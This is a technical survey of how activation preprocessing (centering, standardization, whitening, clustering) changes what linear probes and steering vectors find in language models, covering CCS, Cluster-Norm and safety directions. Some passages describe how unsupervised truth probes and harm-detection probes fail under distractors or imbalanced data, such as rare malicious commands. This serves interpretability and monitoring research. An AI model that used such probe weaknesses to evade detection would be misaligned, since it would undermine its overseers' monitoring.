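The output of the probe w = (2, 0), b = 0 depends only on the appended word. Every "yes" text gets a score of 10 and every "no" text a score of −10, so the predicted answer to every question is "yes". The two probabilities for each question add up to 1, and the loss is about two billionths. The truth probe w = (0, 2) has a loss of 0.014, and its weights would have to be five times as large to match the word probe's loss.

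Ordinary centering doesn't help, because the mean of all four activations is already (0, 0). Burns and colleagues instead center the two groups separately, subtracting the "yes" mean, here (5, 0), from each "yes" activation and the "no" mean, (−5, 0), from each "no" activation. Dimension 1 is then zero everywhere, so the word probe gives 0.5 to every text, for a loss of 0.25. The truth probe's scores don't change.

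### Distracting words

Subtracting a mean removes only the average effect of the appended word. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* how much of its effect can remain. They built prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, then added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They fitted CCS probes to Chinchilla-70B's activations, using 50 random starting points for the probes.

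On the original prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. With the extra words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly. In a second experiment, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property h of the questions, coded as 0 or 1, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. They prove only that such a probe exists, not that it is linear or that training finds it, so their argument depends largely on the experiments.

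A direction that encodes only the extra word, Banana or Shed, gives both texts of a pair the same probability p, so its loss, (2p − 1)² + p², is never below 0.2. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the word can still help satisfy the loss if the model also represents some combination of it and the appended answer, because that combination differs between the two texts.

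In the next table, dimension 1 encodes the appended answer more strongly after Banana than after Shed, and dimension 2 again encodes truth. Each cell lists x⁺, then x⁻.

| Extra word | Right answer | Raw | Centered by answer | Centered by answer within each extra word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | yes | (8, 1), (−8, −1) | (3, 1), (−3, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) |
| Banana | no | (8, −1), (−8, 1) | (3, −1), (−3, 1) | (0, −1), (0, 1) |
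| Shed | yes | (2, 1), (−2, −1) | (−3, 1), (3, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) |
| Shed | no | (2, −1), (−2, 1) | (−3, −1), (3, 1) | (0, −1), (0, 1) |

After CCS's usual centering, dimension 1 has opposite signs in the two texts of every pair, so it satisfies the loss. It separates Banana from Shed, and its values are three times as large as those of the truth dimension.

### Why the larger feature wins

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) traced this preference to the confidence term. Confident probabilities need large scores, and for a given length of w, scores are largest along directions of high variance. On five datasets with Llama-2-7B, probes trained with the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100% accuracy, compared with 60% to 70% for probes trained with the consistency term alone.

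The scaling step matters as well as the centering. Burns et al. divide each group by a single number based on its average vector length, and call this less essential than centering. Farquhar et al. and Laurito et al. describe dividing by the group's standard deviation instead. If they do this separately for each dimension, they are standardizing, which changes which directions have the most variance. None of these papers tests whether that changes the feature a probe finds.

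Burns and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, which computes x⁺ − x⁻ for every pair and takes the first principal component of these differences. It relies on the differences varying most along the truth direction. In their tests it was almost as accurate as CCS (70.1%). But when Schouten and Bloem read activations at the final period instead of the answer word, it scored 51% on statements about cities and 53% on Amazon reviews. The second principal component scored 97% and 92%, which means the truth direction was present but another direction had more variance.

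Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with an eigenvalue problem that has an exact solution. After the usual separate centering, the solution is a direction along which x⁺ + x⁻ varies little compared with the activations themselves. One version subtracts the two variances and the other takes their ratio. The ratio version amounts to whitening the activations first, so standardizing both groups with the same factors wouldn't change its predictions if the covariance matrix is invertible. The two versions were similarly accurate on most datasets. Neither depends on a random starting point, whereas CCS's accuracy on one dataset ranged from 49% to 90% depending on where it started.

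Correcting for variance doesn't guarantee that the top direction represents truth. On COPA, where the task is to pick the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and its accuracy was 53%. The second direction reached 70%, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs, but a researcher without labels would have had to guess to use the second one.

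### Cluster-Norm

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before fitting the probe. Their method, Cluster-Norm, has four steps:

1. Average the two activations of each pair, (x⁺ + x⁻)/2.
2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for the "yes" and the "no" activations.
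4. Fit CCS or the principal-component method to the result.

The averaging is meant to preserve the truth feature. One text of each pair is true and the other false, so truth should cancel in the average, while the extra word is the same in both and remains. If the clusters follow the extra word, step 3 gives the last column of the table above, where only truth is left.

The next table gives probe accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, first with the usual centering and then with Cluster-Norm. Logistic regression, which uses labels, reached 0.94 with random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion.

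| Distractor | CCS | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.51 / 0.81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.69 |

With random words, Cluster-Norm recovered more than half of the gap to the labelled probe. With Alice's opinion, it barely helped the principal-component method, and in Phi-2, one of five other models, it made CCS worse. It also made no difference to how much accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor. With Cluster-Norm, it scored 0.65 and 0.76.

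Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of Farquhar and colleagues' results. In that experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her refusing to label any text as being about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B predicted her view, but none did on Mistral-7B, perhaps because the smaller model represents her view less clearly.

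These experiments all used models that are now old, and a newer test is less favorable to Cluster-Norm. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B judge which of two solutions to a school math problem was correct. Before the model judged, it read a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. Cluster-Norm depends on clusters that correspond to the distractor, and with varied math problems the clusters may correspond to something else. Odd punctuation and changes of tense lowered accuracy less than the professor's endorsement did, mostly by under 5 points.

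### How centering can erase truth

Centering the activations for the two answers separately works only if the right answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. If it is always yes, then every "yes" text is true, and subtracting the mean of the "yes" activations removes the part that represents truth along with the part that represents the word. In the first example, all the activations would become (0, 0).

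The loss grows gradually as the answers become less balanced. Let π be the share of questions whose right answer is yes, with truth again coded as 1 and −1. After centering, the difference between the two texts along the truth dimension is 4(1 − π) when the answer is yes and −4π when it is no. The variance of this difference is 16π(1 − π), which at π = 0.9 is 36% of its value for a balanced dataset, and at π = 0.99 is 4%. A distractor split evenly over the questions keeps all of its variance, so imbalance makes the probe more likely to find the distractor.

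Canavan and colleagues tested this by training on math solutions that were all correct or all incorrect. With only correct solutions, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse than on a balanced set, as the algebra predicts. With only incorrect ones, they did as well or better, which the algebra doesn't predict. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and don't test a cause. One possible explanation is that some mistakes are easier for the model to detect, so the activations differ in how strongly they encode "false". Centering removes only the average, so those differences would remain.

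Imbalance is likely in practice because misbehavior is usually rare. Canavan and colleagues also tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of the methods trained without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

Cluster-Norm makes the problem worse because every cluster must contain both kinds of answer. HDBSCAN could form clusters of as few as five pairs. If the answers are balanced overall and unrelated to the clusters, a cluster of five has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only one kind, and centering then completely removes the truth signal from that cluster.

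The clusters could also be related to the answers. Both texts about a film review contain the review, so their average may well encode its sentiment. If the algorithm grouped positive reviews together, "positive" would be the true completion for every review in that cluster, and step 3 would remove the feature the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the average contains no knowledge, and write that this seems to hold in practice but may need more study.

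### What labels change

CCS is very sensitive to centering because its intercept b can't compensate for a constant difference between the "yes" and "no" activations. The probe predicts "yes" when p⁺ > p⁻, which is equivalent to w·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0 because b cancels. A constant difference therefore shifts w·(x⁺ − x⁻) by the same amount in every prediction.

The labelled probe that Burns and colleagues use for comparison joins x⁺ and x⁻ into one vector. Subtracting the two group means is then ordinary centering of that vector, so it does not affect the labelled probe's optimum if the intercept is free and unpenalized. A labelled probe that follows a random word also has a high training loss, because separating Banana from Shed gets half of the training labels wrong. A distractor that correlates with the labels can still mislead a labelled probe, whether or not the activations are centered.

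Centering within clusters is different because it subtracts a separate vector for each cluster. A single intercept can't undo that, so cluster centering could also harm a probe trained with labels.

CCS also depends on human judgment, since someone has to construct a dataset with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. Researchers still build on CCS, for example in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

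A compromise is to train with labels on an easy task and hope that the probe transfers to a hard one. Canavan and colleagues trained such a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe doesn't use the hard task's training set, so a shortage of malicious examples there can't affect its weights. It detected malicious commands with an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama-3.1-70B, but only 0.67 in the 8B model. On politicians' statements, its predictions matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct.

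## When preparation changes the interpretation

Researchers also fit probes to find out where a model encodes a property, how to change the model's behavior, whether two models represent a property similarly, and what information a model relies on. For these purposes they examine the probe's weights as well as its accuracy, and equally accurate probes with different weights can lead to different conclusions.

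### Ranking neurons and layers

Sajjad and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment to find which neurons encode a word's part of speech. A neuron here is one dimension of one layer's activations. They used Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which joins a word's activations from all layers into one vector, trains a linear classifier on these vectors, and lists the neurons that contribute most. BERT and XLNet each have 9,984 such neurons, including those in the embedding layer.

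Among the neurons selected for predicting parts of speech, BERT's last layer supplied the fewest on raw activations but was among the layers that supplied the most after standardization. Someone who saw only the raw ranking might conclude that this layer has little to do with parts of speech. XLNet's embedding layer supplied no selected neurons on raw activations but more than any other layer after standardization, while the first layer went from supplying the most to supplying relatively few.

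The classifier's penalty can explain such changes. It is an elastic net, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the L2 penalty:

λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ².

The absolute values cause the fit to set many weights to exactly zero. Suppose the neurons are uncorrelated, the labels have variance 1, and the loss is half the average squared error. Neuron j then gets a nonzero weight only if

σⱼ |ρⱼ| > λ₁,

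where ρⱼ is its correlation with the label. On standardized inputs σⱼ is 1, so only the correlation matters.

For example, neuron A has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label, while neuron B has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. With λ₁ = 0.15, a classifier on raw activations keeps only B, because the product of standard deviation and correlation is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. A classifier on standardized activations keeps only A, because both standard deviations become 1 and the products become 0.5 and 0.1.

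Scale matters even more when two neurons carry the same information. If one neuron's values are always three times the other's, the classifier can use either, but the larger one needs only a third of the weight, so the penalty strongly favors it. Neighboring transformer layers share much of their information, so a modest difference in scale between XLNet's embedding layer and its first layer might have been enough to move most of the selected neurons from one to the other.

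When neurons are ranked by raw weight size, low variance can instead raise a neuron's rank if the penalty is weak. Sajjad and colleagues did not test which effect was responsible in BERT and XLNet.

They recommend standardizing before training a classifier, but caution that a neuron's variance may itself indicate its importance in the model. Standardization removes that information. A neuron that barely varies may have little influence on later layers, even if it closely follows the part of speech. The standardized ranking is therefore better for finding where a classifier can read the property. Neither ranking shows which neurons the model uses, because that requires changing the neurons and observing the output.

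### Reading and steering

The direction that reads a property best may not be the one that changes the model's behavior most. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for both uses along the family w_λ, which runs from a covariance-corrected probe at small λ to the plain mean difference at large λ. They used instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, along with Qwen3.5-9B, and read the residual stream a little before the middle of each model.

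They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ as well as the mean difference itself. They used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, which target common misconceptions, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed the directions on one part of each dataset and evaluated them on the rest.

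To steer with a direction w, they replaced an activation h by

h + a‖h‖w,

where the strength a is a fraction of the activation's length. On TruthfulQA, they measured how far steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the beginning of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words.

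Pushing activations harder along a direction usually has a larger effect but also disrupts unrelated text more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at push strengths that caused the same amount of disruption, which they measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences (Kullback–Leibler divergence).

The table gives the range of λ over which each use came within one standard error of its best result. The last column gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

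| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Steering at λ = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

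In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The mean difference itself was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. A researcher who steered with the most accurate truthfulness probe and saw little effect could wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of its representation of truth.

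For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and directions between the two steered better than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half, where its effect was 27% to 56% stronger than the mean difference's.

A simple model, in which only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the behavior, explains most of the pattern. In this model, the effect of w_λ is proportional to its cosine with the mean difference times how hard one can push for the same side effect. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the allowed push was 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. At λ = τ, the model predicts 0.33 to 0.63 times the mean difference's effect. Over the whole family, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00.

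The predictions for Gemma were all too low. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Gemma's mean difference has a large component that helps neither reading nor steering, and this component lowers every direction's cosine with the mean difference. So even for steering, it can be better to remove part of the raw mean difference.

### How robust the split is

The sentiment results depended partly on a mismatch between the texts used to fit the probe and those used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe on up to 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they fitted the directions to the steering prompts instead, the effect at λ = τ fell to 0.22 times that of the mean difference in Llama, 0.34 in Qwen and 0.54 in Gemma. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

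Matching the texts for truthfulness, which meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt, had little effect on Llama and Qwen. But in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ now steered 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Gemma's best steering directions, at λ = 3τ to 10τ, were still closer to the mean difference than its best probes were.

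The order of the two optima was therefore more stable than their exact positions. It held in all six cases with matched texts and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond in every case when the allowed side effect varied from a quarter to four times the original.

The split was smaller for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from questions a model could and couldn't answer correctly, and steered toward it to make the model say it doesn't know. On wrong answers the model gave inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 32, 28 and 18 points for the probe.

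Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that across 36 datasets about the behavior and personality of AI assistants, mean-difference steering was more reliable when the positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering direction. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result because Braun compared different behaviors using one kind of direction, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same behavior. Good separation along the mean difference can be a sign that steering will work, even though changing the direction to improve separation makes steering weaker.

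### One penalty in two models

The same λ can produce a steering direction in one model and an overfitted probe in another. In Llama, τ is about 0.01, so λ = 1 is about 100τ, which is in the range where steering works well. In Gemma, τ is 4,000 to 7,000, so λ = 1 is less than 0.0003τ, below the smallest value that Sadeghi and Becker tested, and the probe overfits.

If a researcher fits penalized least squares to both models' raw activations with λ = 1, they might find that the probe steers Llama but not Gemma, and wrongly attribute the difference to how the models represent the concept. Choosing λ as a multiple of τ avoids this error. Standardizing by within-class standard deviations also avoids it, because τ then equals 1 in every model, but this changes the family, which then ends at the standardized mean difference instead of the raw one.

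Sadeghi and Becker also found a difference between reading and steering when they moved directions between models with linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons. Each kind of direction transferred well only with the conversion rule for its own use, reading or steering.

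The comparison is only approximate, because an AUROC close to 1 barely falls when the classes become less separated. The probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations. This was more than the steering share in 9 of 12 comparisons, all involving the same three models. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

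### Comparing directions between models

Researchers often use the angle between two models' directions to measure how much a representation has changed, but the angle depends on the units. Tsatsos measured it for harmful requests in four base models and two successors of each. One successor was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on outputs of R1, a larger DeepSeek model. The other was the instruction-tuned model from the base model's developer.

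The probes transferred well. Applying a base model's probe to its successors changed the AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the XSTest prompts, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts. Tsatsos kept the base model's means and standard deviations, so the probe was the same vector in raw coordinates for both models. Standardizing each successor with its own statistics would have produced a different raw vector.

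Tsatsos also compared the models' safety directions, which point from the mean activation for safe prompts to the mean activation for unsafe prompts. The next table gives the cosine between the base and distilled models' directions in three coordinate systems. Each value is an average over the eight test splits, with the range in brackets.

| Base model | Both scaled by the base model's SDs | Each scaled by its own SDs | Raw |
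|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) |

The choice of whose standard deviations to use hardly matters. Across the models, including the instruction-tuned ones, the two choices gave results that differed by at most 0.013 at the layers Tsatsos selected for the probes and by at most 0.025 at any layer. Not scaling by standard deviations has a much larger effect. For the 32B model, the scaled cosine corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees and the raw cosine to about 13. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw angle ranged from 8 to 51 degrees depending on the split.

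Tsatsos attributes this instability to a few coordinates with very large values and doesn't interpret the raw cosines. Even one such coordinate can make two models look similar. Suppose the class means differ by 10 in one outlier dimension in both models. Across the other dimensions, the mean difference has length 5 in each model, but the two models' differences are perpendicular. The raw cosine is 100/125 = 0.8, even though the models agree only in the outlier dimension.

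If the outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, scaling reduces the cosine to 0.0004. With 200 prompts per class, a difference of 10 in the outlier dimension is only one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance in which prompts are in the training set. The same prompts could produce the same chance difference in a base model and its successor, which would raise their raw cosine even if they shared no representation of harm.

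Even the scaled angle was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked. The safety direction rotated by 31 to 35 degrees under distillation and by 17 to 34 degrees under instruction tuning, with no clear relation to the change in AUROC. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These control directions rotated by comparable amounts under distillation.

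If both classes were round clouds of equal size and rotation were the only cause of lost separation, a transferred probe would keep a fraction of the successor's class separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle. For the distilled models, this would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may therefore have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the scores.

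The cosine between the weights of the base model's probe and the distilled model's own probe was 0.67 to 0.77 in raw coordinates and 0.71 to 0.80 with each model's own scaling. Tsatsos doesn't treat these cosines as measurements of rotation, because two penalized probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree.

The results also don't fully support the name "safety direction." On OR-Bench, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Their AUROC there was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the prompt text, so the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

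### Angles between subspaces

Whitening can change the angle between two directions even more than standardization can, because it also removes correlations. For example, suppose the activations have within-class standard deviations of 5 and 1. The directions (5, 1) and (5, −1) are 23 degrees apart in raw coordinates, but whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) encountered this effect in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, a study of how language models keep track of two things at once. They wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. One timer counted the sentences since the last change of language, and the other counted those since the last change of topic.

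In ten models, one study recorded a middle layer's residual stream at the end of each sentence. It subtracted each document's mean and the average trend over sentence positions, then reduced the activations to 100 principal components. For each timer, it averaged the activations at each of three timer values, and these three averages defined a plane for that timer.

The smallest angle between a line in the language plane and a line in the topic plane averaged 53.9 degrees, compared with 79.7 degrees for unrelated planes, so the language and topic timers seem to share part of their representation. But when the activations were whitened with the within-class covariance before the planes were computed, the angle rose to the range of unrelated planes, and it became harder to decode one timer from the other's plane. Zhang and Marin-Llobet conclude that shared covariance contributes to the overlap.

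Both angles can be correct because they measure different things. The raw angle determines how much pushing the activations along one plane also moves them along the other. The whitened angle measures overlap relative to the variation within each class, which matters for telling timer values apart.

Amplified noise could also explain part of the rise after whitening, because planes made mostly of noise would look unrelated too. Computing the whitened planes separately on two halves of the documents would test this. If each timer's plane were nearly the same in both halves, noise would be an unlikely explanation.

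Zhang and Marin-Llobet also removed each plane from the activations and trained new decoders. Removing the language plane eliminated 84% of the above-chance accuracy for the language timer but only 2.8% for the topic timer. Removing the topic plane eliminated 57% for the topic timer and 1.6% for the language timer. This is much less interference than one would expect from the raw angle alone.

Moving activations within the language plane also changed a decoder's output more reliably than it changed the models' text. When an activation was moved from one timer value's mean toward another's, the decoder gave the intended value in 94.2% of cases. The one such shift tested on the models' text had no consistent effect specific to that timer.

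### Directions left in the wrong coordinates

To test whether a model relies on what a probe reads, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. If ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1, the removal is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

For a probe with weights v on standardized activations, ŵ must be computed from the converted weights vⱼ/σⱼ. Jiang points out that removing v instead takes out a different direction from the one along which the probe scored activations.

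Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the standardized probe has weights (1, 1). Its raw weights are (0.1, 1), and removing that direction sets every score to zero. Removing (1, 1) from the raw activations instead leaves a score of

−0.45(h₁ − h₂).

The scores now vary about three times as much as before, and their correlation with the original scores is −0.63. The probe's information remains, partly with its sign reversed, so the model's performance after this removal is not evidence about the probe's direction.

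One can also do the whole removal in standardized coordinates and then convert the activations back. This also sets the scores to zero, but it moves the raw activations along (10, 1) instead of (0.1, 1). The two valid methods can therefore affect the model differently, so a paper should specify which one it used.

Steering with a vector that hasn't been converted back to raw coordinates causes a similar error. In example A from the algebra of directions, the mean difference is (10, 2) in raw coordinates and (0.1, 2) after standardization. Adding (0.1, 2) to raw activations shifts them in a direction 76 degrees from the intended one.

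Converting a direction to raw coordinates also matters when researchers interpret it through the model's vocabulary, because the model's output matrix takes vectors in those coordinates. Tsatsos therefore used the raw safety direction to find its highest-scoring tokens. In the 14B Qwen base model, these included "anonymous" and "contraception", but in Llama-3.1-8B they were unreadable word fragments. Tsatsos does not rely on these lists for the conclusions.

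### Why a new probe can still find the property

Removing a correctly converted probe direction usually doesn't remove the information. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, removed a probe's direction, and fitted a new probe to what remained. In a transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. In a Mamba model that tracked whether the number of ones was odd or even, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

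The difference between filters and patterns helps explain this. In example B, the best probe is (1, −0.9) and the mean difference is (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction leaves the class means different, so a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the direction of the mean difference leaves only dimension 2, which has the same mean in both classes, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

Removing the raw mean difference makes the two class means equal on the data used to compute it. A least-squares or logistic probe fitted to those data then does best with all its weights at zero. Removing the standardized mean difference, converted as reading weights are, doesn't guarantee this. For a property with two classes, the vector to remove is therefore the raw mean difference, although the class means may still differ slightly on new data. Jiang's experiments removed probe directions, so they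 don't test removing the raw mean difference.

Jiang instead removed one probe direction after another, stopping when new probes performed at chance or after 100 directions. This reversed the conclusion about what the models rely on. On the odd-or-even task and a task about composing permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspaces reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 3.9% for random subspaces of the same size.

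The probe and the intervention also have to use the same activations. For Pythia, a common software interface returns the last layer's activations after the final LayerNorm, but an intervention on the last block changes the activations before that LayerNorm. Jiang had to discard one comparison because its probe and intervention used different versions of the activations.

Centering also matters for removal, because the formula above removes the activations' mean along ŵ as well as their variation. If the activations average 100 along ŵ with a standard deviation of 1, the removal shifts each one by about 100. The model may then fail because of the shift rather than because it lost the information. Subtracting ((h − μ)·ŵ)ŵ instead removes the variation but leaves the mean in place.
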